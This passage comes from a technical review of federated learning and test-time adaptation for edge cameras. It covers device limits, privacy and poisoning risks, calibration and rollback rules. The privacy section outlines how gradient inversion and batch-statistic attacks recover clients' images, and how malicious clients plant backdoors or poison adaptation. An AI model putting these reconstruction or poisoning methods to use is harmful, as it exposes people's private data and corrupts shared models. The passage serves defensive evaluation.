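*Fed-ADE* reports an average running time of 109.5 seconds in a simulation on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor, two RTX 3090 graphics cards and 256 GB of memory. This doesn't show how long an edge device such as a camera would take, and the simulation had no slow uploads or dropped connections. The result is more useful for comparing methods on the same machine, where Fed-POE, another federated method, took 130.7 seconds and four methods that adapt each client separately took between 1,243 and 2,631 seconds.

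The results for *FedCTTA* also come from a simulation, with 20 clients. The time and memory figures for *BoTTA*, *LeanTTA* and *NEO* come from tests on real boards, with the possible exception of LeanTTA's memory column. Forsman and Jakobson also used real boards, but they tested detectors that need labels.

### What each class of device can run

| Device | Feasible detection | Feasible adaptation | Evidence |
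|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, under 1 MB of working memory | Very small screening model with a stored threshold | New model or threshold from the server, or a purpose-built system such as TinyTTA | Estimated from model sizes |
| Pi Zero 2W, 512 MB | Softmax, energy or Mahalanobis score, and MMD over stored features | LeanTTA, or EATA with large batches if the network's activations are small | Device tests for adaptation, estimates for detection |
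| Pi 4B, 8 GB | The same, plus a FOOGD score model | NEO or new normalisation statistics in use, with occasional SHOT on several hundred stored images | Device tests for NEO and SHOT, estimates for the rest |
| Phone | Similar to a Pi 4B | Forward-only methods in use, and gradient methods while charging | Estimated, with no phone measurements in these studies |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | The same as a Pi 4B, at higher frame rates | NEO on a large network such as ViT-Base, or periodic gradient methods | Device tests for adaptation, estimates for detection |
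| Hospital workstation with a fast connection | DIsoN for a few doubtful scans, despite its large transfers | Gradient methods with large batches, including CoTTA | Estimated from published running times |

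## Privacy leaks and malicious clients

Every message a camera sends, from a full model to a single bus count, depends on its footage. Keeping the footage on the camera limits what the server receives, but not what it can infer from those messages. A dishonest client can also use its messages to influence every other client's model. The remedies conflict, because protecting privacy requires hiding a client's update, while catching an attacker usually requires inspecting it. Both remedies can also hide the shifts that the server is meant to detect.

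### Leaks from model updates

In a gradient inversion attack, the server follows the training protocol but tries to rebuild a client's images from the update the client sends. It starts with a random image, computes the update this image would produce, and adjusts the image until the computed update matches the one it received.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested these attacks with one image per batch and known labels, which favours the attacker. Three object detectors leaked nothing recognisable when the clients trained in the usual way. Among five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image. Small design choices can matter a lot. A ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution leaked recognisable content, while one of the same size that normalises afterwards did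 not.

Batch-normalisation statistics leak in a simpler way. After one training step, a layer's running mean is usually 90% the old value and 10% the mean of the client's batch. The server knows the old value because it sent it, so it can solve for the batch mean:

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

In the earlier fog example, the stored mean was 10 and the foggy mean was 5. The camera would send 9.5, and the server could recover the foggy mean by calculating 95 − 90 = 5. The camera would still reveal the foggy mean if it sent only its normalisation layers to save bandwidth.

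*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a much worse leak in networks whose first layer is fully connected. If only one image $x$ in a batch activates a neuron, the gradient of that neuron's weights is $cx$ and the gradient of its bias is $c$, for some scalar $c$, so dividing the first by the second gives the exact image. The attacker then subtracts this image's contribution from the other neurons' gradients, which often leaves another neuron with only one image, and repeats the process. The attack recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

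The attack needs the gradient from a single batch. The city's cameras take many training steps before sending an update, and a ResNet starts with a convolution, so the attack wouldn't work on them as it stands. Valadi and colleagues exclude servers that tamper with the model and attackers who already know what the client's images tend to look like. The risk therefore depends on the network and the training procedure, and an audit of one federation is weak evidence about the risk in another.

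Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and Valadi and colleagues report that the project ended as a result.

### Leaks from prototypes and other summaries

A class prototype contains much less information than a model, but a server can attack it in much the same way, by adjusting an input until its features match the prototype. *PROTEAN* (2025), which describes a federated system for detecting network intrusions, tests this attack on two datasets. The mean squared error between the reconstruction and the true class average was 74 and 67, compared with 1,113 and 1,380 for random guesses. The attack recovers the class average well, but not the individual records behind it. If a camera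 has only one bus image, however, the bus prototype is that image's feature vector, so the attack would target the image itself.

A server may also try to infer whether a client trained on a particular image. Training images tend to lie closer to their class prototype than other images. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests an attack based on this difference. On digit images without added noise, the attack's AUROC was 60.9%, not far above chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified about 6% of the training images, although this figure varied widely.

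*Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar attack on feature means. The server simulates means with and without the candidate image and checks which fit the uploaded mean better. Each of $n$ images has weight $1/n$ in the mean, so clients with little data are probably the most exposed.

In ShiftEx, clients send their class proportions openly, so no attack is needed to learn them. *Whispers of Data* (2025) warns that these proportions can expose the preferences of a person or institution. A clinic may not want to disclose its share of positive scans, though the share of buses at a junction is hardly secret. FLUX and FEROMA descriptors include averages for each class, so attacks on prototypes should partly work on them too, but compression removes detail.

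There is little evidence on whether density models leak private data. In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024), clients share a distribution of features for each class, which is fairly close to what FOOGD's score model learns. An attempt to rebuild a training image from these distributions produced only shapeless noise, but the paper illustrates this with a single image, and a stronger attack might succeed. *PPFPL* (2025) cites an inversion attack that recovers private training images from prototypes.

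*FedHide* (2024) sends a nearby proxy in place of each true prototype, which reduced leakage while keeping accuracy similar. It also found that gradients from an untrained model leak more than those from a trained one, so the first rounds of training may need the most protection.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute a sum without seeing the individual terms. In a simple version, each pair of cameras agrees on a secret random number, which one camera adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks random, but the secret numbers cancel in the total. If a camera drops out midway, its numbers no longer cancel, so practical protocols need a way to recover.

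Masking individual reports makes shifts harder to detect. Suppose three cameras with equal traffic report bus shares of 10%, 10% and 60%. The server receives only the average, about 27%, which doesn't show whether one camera has a diverted bus route or all three have somewhat more buses. ShiftEx couldn't group the cameras by their features, and FEROMA couldn't match their profiles. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, point out that masking also prevents the server from checking individual updates for signs of an attack.

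Tools that need only totals still work. For example, the city can count how many of its 300 cameras have raised an alarm, or run the search for a pooled threshold. Anything a camera does on its own, such as abstaining, is also unaffected.

Secure aggregation controls who sees each message, but it does not limit what can be learned from the averaged model, which every client can still see. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, also count the end users of the finished model among the possible attackers.

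### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of outputs $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one record can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee offers hardly any protection. During training, the usual method is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum length and then add random noise. Clipping limits how far one record can move the result, which determines how much noise is needed.

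Noise can hide a shift as well as a record. Suppose a camera reports the share of buses among 400 independent images, and this share rises from 10% to 15%. Even without added noise, the reported share varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so the rise is 3.3 times the normal variation. Replacing one image changes the share by at most 0.25 points. With Laplace noise, a standard choice, the results are:

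| What the noise protects | $\varepsilon$ | Typical size of the noise | Rise relative to total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 3.3 |
| One image | 1 | 0.35 points | 3.2 |
| One image | 0.1 | 3.5 points | 1.3 |
| All the camera's images | 1 | 141 points | 0.04 |

Protecting one image at $\varepsilon = 1$ barely affects the camera's report here. But a bus that appears in 20 of the 400 images is protected only at $\varepsilon = 20$. Protecting everything the camera recorded makes the report useless.

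Combining the two techniques helps if the server needs only the overall trend. If each of the 300 cameras adds the noise in the last row separately, their average still has about 8 points of noise. If they instead add noise once to a securely computed average, 0.47 points are enough, because one camera can change that average by at most a third of a percentage point. A citywide rise of 5 points would then stand out, though the server still couldn't detect a rise at one camera.

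FOOGD sends its score models without this kind of noise. Among later systems, FEROMA adds noise to its profiles and *PROTEAN* adds it to its prototypes, which are class averages. The noise made *PROTEAN*'s prototypes harder to reconstruct and hardly affected its detection of network attacks, but some leakage remained. *PROTEAN* reports the noise level but not $\varepsilon$, so it's hard to know how strong the protection is. Its tests also don't show how much adding noise would lower FOOGD's AUROC.

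### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

A malicious client can send an update that damages the shared model. A common defence is to combine the clients' updates by taking the median for each parameter instead of the average. Suppose five cameras send changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0 for one parameter, and the 5.0 comes from an attacker. The average is 1.12, but the median is 0.2, so the attack has little effect.

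Now suppose the fifth camera is honest and sends a change of 3.0 because it's the only one with fog. The median is still 0.2, so the model learns almost nothing about fog. The server receives only the numbers, so it can't tell whether an outlier comes from an honest camera or a malicious one.

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, combined the median with differential privacy to train a network attack detector across ten clients. The test data contained only five examples of Worms, a very rare attack. The detector caught one of them (20%) at $\varepsilon = 1$ and four or five (80–100%) at $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it also caught 52.5% of Shellcode attacks, another rare kind. Training settings mattered even more. At $\varepsilon = 1$, adjusting an unsuitable learning rate raised the F1 score, which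 combines precision and recall, from 0.007 to 0.738.

Every test with privacy noise used the median, so these results don't show that it made matters worse. The clients also had similar data, so none of them resembled a lone camera in fog.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, measured directly how often defences reject honest clients. One of the ten clients in each round tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong answer when a certain pattern appears. These are the CIFAR-100 results for mild and severe skew between clients:

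| Defence | Attackers caught, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Honest clients rejected, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Attackers caught, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Honest clients rejected, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 98% | 22.4% | 2% | 33.1% |
| Flame | 97% | 22.6% | 5% | 32.8% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95% | 47.0% | 76% | 43.6% |
| Coward | 98% | 2.9% | 98% | 8.6% |

Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. Its figures imply that it rejects three clients per round at both levels of skew, since 0.98 + 9 × 0.224 and 0.02 + 9 × 0.331 both come to about three. These usually include the attacker under mild skew, but under severe skew all three are nearly always honest. Flame's figures fit the same pattern. Skew therefore mainly affects which clients these defences reject, rather than how many. In a separate analysis on CIFAR-10, Li, Gu and colleagues found that honest clients with larger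 updates were more likely to be misjudged, and clients with unusual data often send such updates.

These rules also favor whichever clients are in the majority. When half the CIFAR-10 clients planted the same backdoor, Multi-Krum rejected 97% of the honest clients but only 3% of the attackers. If fog covered most of the city, the rules could treat the cameras in clear air as outliers.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) considers wrongly rejecting honest clients less critical when most clients are honest. This is reasonable for average accuracy, which changes little if ten of 300 similar cameras are lost, but not for detecting shift, because those ten may be the only cameras recording mist.

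### Backdoor detectors and OOD bias

*BackdoorIndicator* (2024) detects backdoored models without comparing clients' updates. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it on OOD images with random labels. A malicious client's backdoor training tends to preserve what the model learned from these images, while honest training tends to erase it. The server therefore tests each returned model on the images and flags any that still has at least 95% accuracy on those assigned to any one class.

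This method can mistake honest clients for malicious ones because networks often assign OOD images confidently to one class. If an honest client's model classifies every handwritten letter as a truck, it gets a perfect score on the letters that happen to have the label "truck". In tests by Li, Gu and colleagues, the method flagged between 23% and 58% of honest clients across three datasets.

Their own method, Coward, reverses the test by treating a model as suspicious if it has lost a watermark. The server plants this watermark, a harmless backdoor of its own, and an attacker's backdoor tends to overwrite it. Confident answers on OOD images therefore distort the results less. In the main tests, Coward flagged between 1.6% and 9.6% of honest clients. An attacker who guessed a new watermark label every round reduced the detection rate to 62.5%, but the backdoor then worked only 22.9% of the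 time.

Honest clients with very skewed data are still the most likely to lose the watermark. With 30 cameras per round, a false rejection rate of 8.6% would mean rejecting two or three honest ones. If these were usually the harbour cameras, the shared model would learn little about mist. The tests varied only the class mix, so they don't show what fog would do. Coward also needs to inspect individual models, so it can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

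Reducing the influence of suspicious clients may be safer than rejecting them. *FedCAP* (2024) builds a separate aggregate for each client, and its anomaly detector rejected no honest clients in most tests. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, the detector missed every malicious client, but accuracy fell by less than one point on average because their updates had little influence on the honest clients' models.

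*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss et al., 2025) gives each client a reputation that changes from round to round. Suspicious clients get less weight but can regain trust, though the least trusted get no weight at all. FLARE computes reputations from updates that already contain privacy noise, so the server never needs the exact updates. A camera in sudden fog could still lose reputation just when its data become useful.

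### How FLood weights unusual data

FLood, the method in *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection*, isn't a defence against attackers, but it involves the same trade-off. Each client reports its amount of data $n_c$ and its model's average confidence $\phi_c$, and the server computes the client's weight as

$$p_c = \text{Norm}\big(\text{Norm}(n_c) + \alpha\,\text{Norm}(\phi_c)\big)$$

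Here $\alpha = 0.5$ sets how much confidence affects the weights and is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. Suppose Norm scales the values so that they add up to one, and three cameras with equal amounts of data report confidences of 10, 10 and 4. The first two each get a weight of 36%, and the third, which is in fog, gets 28% instead of 33%.

In FLood, each client gives more weight in its own training to unusual images (those with low confidence), while the server gives less weight to clients whose images are unusual overall. On CIFAR-10 with severe skew, FedAvg reached 72.8%. The server's weighting alone added 1.7 points, and the clients' weighting alone added 9.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning more from unusual images, so a federation worried about losing its foggy cameras could keep the clients' weighting and drop the server's.

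The confidence score is also an unreliable measure of how typical a client is. FLood computes it with the client's own model after local training, so a camera that has learned fog well may report high confidence. A malicious client can make up its score. Under the same assumption about Norm, one of 30 equal cameras could raise its weight from 3% to nearly 36% by reporting an enormous value. The server could cap the reported scores, but the paper doesn't test any attacks.

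### Poisoning unlabelled adaptation

An attacker can interfere with a camera without access to the network. Sen and Dasgupta note that manipulating the input stream is enough to distort a model's results. Each hostile image affects only its own prediction unless the model is adapting, in which case it can also affect later ones.

In the earlier normalisation example, a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so a truck's value of 14 is normalised to 1. Suppose a quarter of a batch consists of hostile images with values around 30 and the same spread. The mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to about 9.5, so the truck's normalised value falls to −0.1. If the camera blends in only 10% of the new statistics, the
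 value is about 0.7, which is much closer to the original 1.

Entropy minimisation would reinforce any confident mistakes the model makes on an attacker's images, and filtering out uncertain images doesn't help if the model's predictions on the attacker's images are confident. LeanTTA's resets limit how long the damage lasts, and the online version of ATP limits how large the damage is. But their published tests used corrupted or unevenly distributed images, so they don't measure protection against images chosen by an attacker.

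A hostile client can harm other clients. In FEROMA, it could copy the profile of a foggy camera and send a bad model with it. In the earlier example, camera B's new model combined those of two misty cameras. If one of them were hostile, it would supply about half of B's model, and using a median wouldn't help because the median of two values is their average. Methods that share prototypes have a similar weakness. *PPFPL* describes clients that alter their images or labels and upload the resulting prototypes. Ten compromised cameras could also trigger the citywide fog alarm when there is no fog.

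Tory et al. and Li, Gu et al. tested only attacks on training with labels, so their detection rates may not carry over to unlabelled adaptation. A simple precaution is to keep a few hundred labelled summer images on each camera and restore the saved model if accuracy on them falls sharply. This would catch a general loss of accuracy, but it would miss a backdoor and any error that appears only in fog.

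## How well reliability holds under shift

Suppose camera B adapts to the November fog and then classifies 78% of foggy vehicles correctly, up from 74%. The city still doesn't know whether the camera will work when the fog lifts, whether it still flags scooters, or whether it has become too sure of its mistakes. A better average across the city could also hide one camera that got much worse. Each of these needs its own check against the unadapted model:

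| Check | What to measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted data | Share of foggy vehicles classified correctly | Adaptation that does harm |
| Accuracy on the original data afterwards | The same share on saved July images | Forgetting |
| OOD detection after adaptation | AUROC, and errors at the stored threshold | Scooters that now pass as bicycles |
| Calibration | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Confident mistakes |
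| Worst-served client | All of the above, camera by camera | Harm hidden by the average |

The original and adapted models should be tested on the same labelled images. Suppose that, out of 500 images, adaptation corrects 40 classifications and introduces 20 new errors, a gain of 4 percentage points. If adaptation made no real difference, the two counts would typically differ by about $\sqrt{60} \approx 8$, so a difference of 20 is fairly strong evidence of improvement. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 500 images, the same gain would be only 1.5 times the typical chance variation.

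Abstention complicates the accuracy checks because accuracy on accepted images means little without the share of images accepted. A camera that rejects half of all cars in fog and classifies 95% of the rest correctly has correctly classified only 47.5% of the total.

### Adaptation can make a model worse

T3A is an adaptation method that rebuilds the final layer from the features of test images, grouped by the model's own predictions. Liao and colleagues applied it to FedAvg models and measured accuracy on brightened images:

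| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10, no adaptation | CIFAR-10, T3A | CIFAR-100, no adaptation | CIFAR-100, T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.4% | 61.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 82.9% | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| 5.0 | 85.1% | 85.0% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the same method on the same kind of shift loses 4 points on one dataset and gains 4 on CIFAR-100. A weak starting model doesn't explain the loss, because the CIFAR-100 model is the weaker of the two. T3A did better when the test images were in a style missing from training. It raised accuracy on cartoons from 62.6% to 75.7%, and average accuracy over four held-out styles from 71.5% to 75.9%.

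The result can also depend on which images the test includes. Zhu and colleagues tested a personal prompt with and without Tent on CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Adding Tent lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 24.2% on corrupted images and from 90.1% to 88.5% on the client's own images, but raised it from 43.9% to 47.4% on other clients' images. A test on only other clients' images would have made Tent look useful.

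### Forgetting and long streams

Most tests end after a few thousand images, but a traffic camera runs for years. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, used long streams of ImageNet photographs in which one corruption gradually fades into another. These are some of their results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
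|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| RoTTA | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

CoTTA and RoTTA were designed for changing streams, but on the easy stream they did much worse than no adaptation. EATA worked well on two streams and collapsed on the third. ROID, which keeps mixing the original weights back into the adapted model, was the only one of the four methods that helped on all three streams.

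Test-time adaptation can fail simply because it runs for longer. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) ran one adaptation method, Tent, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with settings chosen on another dataset. Its accuracy was 59.6% in one pass. When they repeated the sequence ten times, accuracy was 28.7% with settings chosen in the same way, but 60.4% with the best available settings.

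A collapsed model may also become less accurate on its original task. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100 in a row. EATA's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 77 points on average, so its average accuracy was at most about 23%. Its accuracy on held-out original images was within 2 points of its accuracy on the corrupted ones, on average. Testing on the saved July images would therefore reveal this kind of collapse.

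However, they can't show that a model works in fog. With CoTTA in the same test, accuracy differed by 46 points between the original and corrupted images.

### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it's right about 80% of the time when it gives its top class a probability of 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts $n$ labelled predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

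$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. With 100 vehicles in three bins, the calculation could look like this:

| Average confidence | Vehicles | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 6.0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
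| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 points |

The ECE is 8%. The gap between overall confidence (85%) and overall accuracy (78%) is slightly smaller, at 7 points, because underconfidence in the bottom bin partly cancels the overconfidence in the other bins.

Small samples inflate ECE. With 100 labels spread over ten bins, an accuracy of 80% in a bin is uncertain by about 13 points. A perfectly calibrated model would then appear to have an ECE of roughly 10%, so a camera with few labels should use two or three bins.

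A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. On a road where 85% of vehicles are cars, a model that answers "car, 85%" for every image has an ECE of zero. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared training losses on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and the loss with the lowest ECE (3.7%) also had the lowest accuracy (29.8%, against 34.2% for Tent). They therefore also report negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

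### Does adaptation make models overconfident?

Kim and colleagues found that Tent lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 21.1% to 6.9%. Calibration improved because accuracy rose from 53.6% to 67.8% while average confidence stayed at 74.6%. The adapted model was still overconfident, so the result does not contradict the usual warning that entropy minimisation causes overconfidence. Models adapted with the three other methods in the comparison were also overconfident, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

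*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports the opposite trend over time. When Tent adapted to CIFAR-10 images with one unchanging type of noise, calibration error tripled between the initial and final models. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) also reports growing overconfidence on three datasets. The findings are compatible if accuracy gains outweigh the rise in confidence on some streams, or early in adaptation but not later. A single ECE for the whole stream would hide that change, so it makes sense to compute ECE separately for early and late images.

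Adapting more aggressively can improve accuracy while harming calibration. When Kim and colleagues doubled Tent's loss on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.6%, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 6.4% to 7.3%. Calibration can be far worse in vision-language models. On corrupted CIFAR-100, Tent with ten steps per batch left one such model with 31.3% accuracy and an ECE of 48.1%.

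Some of this miscalibration can be corrected. MIRA randomly perturbs the final layer and gives less weight to images whose predictions change. Adding it to Tent on corrupted CIFAR-100 lowered ECE from 6.9% to 4.5% and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. On ImageNet, though, it used 3.7 times as much memory as the unadapted model, compared with 2.2 times for Tent. For prompts tuned on one image at a time, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut average ECE from 11.9% to 5.4% by correcting the confidence afterwards and combining predictions from several altered copies of the image.

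### Detection after adaptation

Adaptation can make a detector fail at its existing threshold without changing its AUROC. Suppose a camera flags images as out-of-distribution when their top class probability is below 0.6. Before adaptation, scooters get about 0.5 and cars 0.8. Entropy minimisation raises these to 0.7 and 0.95. Cars still rank above scooters, so AUROC may be as good as before, but the camera now accepts every scooter. FPR95 would not reveal this either, because it uses a new threshold set from the adapted model's scores, while the camera keeps its old one.

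Liao and colleagues test both adaptation and detection. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, T3A's AUROC is 63.6%, against 58.1% for plain FedAvg. At the two milder levels of skew, T3A's AUROC and FPR95 both match FedAvg's to two decimal places. The matching T3A scores probably come from the unadapted model, which makes the gain at $\alpha = 0.1$ hard to interpret.

FedTHE adapts to each image by choosing how to mix two final layers, while FedRoD has a similar pair of layers but doesn't adapt. At $\alpha = 0.1$, FedTHE has a slightly higher AUROC than FedRoD (82.0% against 81.0%) but a clearly worse FPR95 (58.1% against 48.0%). At $\alpha = 0.5$, FedTHE is worse on both. The two methods also train differently, so adaptation may not be the cause of these differences.

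### How test protocols bias the results

Dividing one dataset among simulated clients gives them all images from the same kind of camera, labelled in the same way. Dividing the data this way probably exaggerates the differences between methods, because the artificial split often has exactly the structure a method exploits. For example, FEROMA's large lead over earlier methods nearly disappeared on the two datasets with natural differences between clients.

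Synthetic corruptions tend to make adaptation look too good. They are often severe, and they change every image in the same way, which suits methods that re-estimate a few statistics. Cygert and colleagues measured how much the gains shrink on other kinds of shift. They also compared the best settings, chosen with the test labels, with settings chosen by accuracy on the original data:

| Test images | No adaptation | Tent, best settings | Tent, chosen on original data | EATA, best settings | EATA, chosen on original data |
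|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 18.0% | 31.4% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 28.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 53.6% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Drawings, sculptures and similar (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 38.9% | 37.4% | 43.1% | 37.2% |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Objects in other styles (DomainNet) | 54.7% | 52.2% | 49.9% | 54.4% | 50.2% |

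On newly collected photographs, the closest of these to an ordinary change of camera, neither method gains more than 0.2 points. On DomainNet, both make results worse even with the best settings. These tests used batches of only ten images, which probably hurt both methods. MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then resets, gained 4.5 points on the new photographs. However, it works by altering copies of each image, and some of those alterations resemble the benchmark corruptions, which may give it an unfair advantage on corrupted images.

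Choosing settings with test labels also makes adaptation look better than it is, especially for methods with many settings. On corrupted ImageNet, EATA's lead over Tent shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.9 when settings are chosen without those labels. Liao and colleagues report each method's best result, so their numbers may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

Choosing settings on held-out corruptions and then testing on other datasets, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends, isn't always safe. With settings chosen on corrupted CIFAR-100, EATA reached 14.6% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet, less than the unadapted model. Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy is even worse, and left Tent at 1.5%. Using labels for 100 random test images to choose settings raised EATA to 32.3%, about halfway from the original-data result to the best one. In most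 other cases, the result with 100 labels was within a point of the best.

Scoring a model on the same images it has just adapted to also biases the result. The score is probably too high for a camera that adapts during one hour and uses the new model in the next. The tests by Danilowski and colleagues avoid this bias because the device adapts once on stored images and then uses the resulting model without further changes. Lee and colleagues avoid it by scoring each batch before adapting to it.

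Detectors perform better on OOD test sets that differ greatly from the training data than they would on scooters. DIsoN, for example, was almost perfect on images from entirely different medical uses but far weaker on more moderate changes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A camera can't measure its own accuracy after conditions change, but it can estimate it. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which matches its accuracy only if the model is well calibrated. When image corruptions changed over time, Lee and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 41 on CIFAR-100, averaged over six adaptation methods. The errors were largest when a model had collapsed, because it was then almost always confident and usually wrong.

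Their own method, AETTA, tests whether predictions survive small disruptions to the network:

1. Classify a batch of images normally.
2. Classify it ten more times, each time switching off a random part of the network (dropout).
3. Compute the share of predictions that differ from the normal ones, $d$.
4. Average all the predicted probabilities and compute their entropy, $E$. Compare it with the largest possible value, $E_{\max}$, and estimate the error rate as

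$$\widehat{\text{error}} = d \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}$$

The entropy factor is meant to detect collapse. A model that labels every input a car may do so consistently, which makes $d$ small, but its average prediction has low entropy. If 20% of predictions change and the entropy is 80% of its maximum, the entropy factor is 1.95 and the estimated error is 0.20 × 1.95, or 39%.

On the same changing corruptions, AETTA was off by 6 points on both CIFAR datasets and 9 on ImageNet. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse but too coarse to detect a 5-point drop. Its error was larger in some settings, such as 20 points for EATA on CIFAR-100 when each corruption came separately.

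The city's traffic would cause a more basic problem, because the formula treats evenly spread predictions as normal. On a road with 85% cars and 5% of each other class, the entropy is 42% of its maximum even when every prediction is right. The factor is then 13, so if 5% of predictions change under dropout, AETTA estimates an error of 66%. Replacing $E_{\max}$ with the camera's usual entropy in July would help, at least until the traffic changes.

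*Fed-ADE* estimates a federated client's loss by reweighting each class's loss on the original data. This assumes that each class still looks the same, so the estimate can't account for a change such as fog. Like any estimate made without labels, it also misses a change in the labelling rule.

### When to roll back

A rough estimate can still be useful if the camera only has to decide whether to restore its saved model. Lee and colleagues reset the model if the last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before, or if the estimate falls below a floor, such as 20%. This is how the rule changed accuracy on a stream of 15 corruptions:

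| Adaptation method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| EATA | +48.6 points |
| Tent | +36.8 points |
| CoTTA | +1.6 points |
| SoTTA | −5.0 points |
| SAR | −5.7 points |
| RoTTA | −6.0 points |

The average gain is 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 points from resetting exactly when the corruption changes. Nearly all of the 11.7-point gain comes from the recovery of two methods that had collapsed. Three stable methods lost 5 or 6 points because the resets discarded useful adaptation.

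A floor of 20% wouldn't protect the city. On the road with 85% cars, a model that calls everything a car is 85% accurate, even though it misses every bus, truck and bicycle. The rule of Lim and colleagues would suit this road better, because it monitors how concentrated the predictions are. It averages the logits over a batch, turns them into probabilities $\hat p_c$ and computes

$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

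$C$ is −1.39 when four classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has all the probability. The camera resets when $C$ rises above its running average. With 85% cars, $C$ is usually about −0.59. If the model drifts towards classifying everything as a car and the probabilities become 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, $C$ rises to −0.17 and triggers a reset. A very gradual collapse could still go undetected because the running average would rise along with $C$.

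The reset starts with the layers nearest the output and includes more of the network the further $C$ has risen. Together with a mechanism that restores important earlier adjustments, it raised ROID's accuracy on the hard stream from 12.5% to 22.2%. Full resets at fixed intervals reached 15.4%. A sudden convoy of lorries could trigger an unnecessary reset, but Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets helped, probably because the model would otherwise have adapted badly to such a lopsided batch.

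### How many labels are enough

A small labelled sample avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose the saved model was right 90% of the time in July and the city wants to know if the adapted model has fallen to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For accuracies $p_0$ and $p_1$, the number of labels is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

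With $p_0 = 0.90$ and $p_1 = 0.85$, the numerator is 0.79 and the denominator is 0.05, which gives about 250 labels. The city would then expect 25 errors at the old accuracy and 37 or 38 at the new one, and could raise an alarm at 34.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

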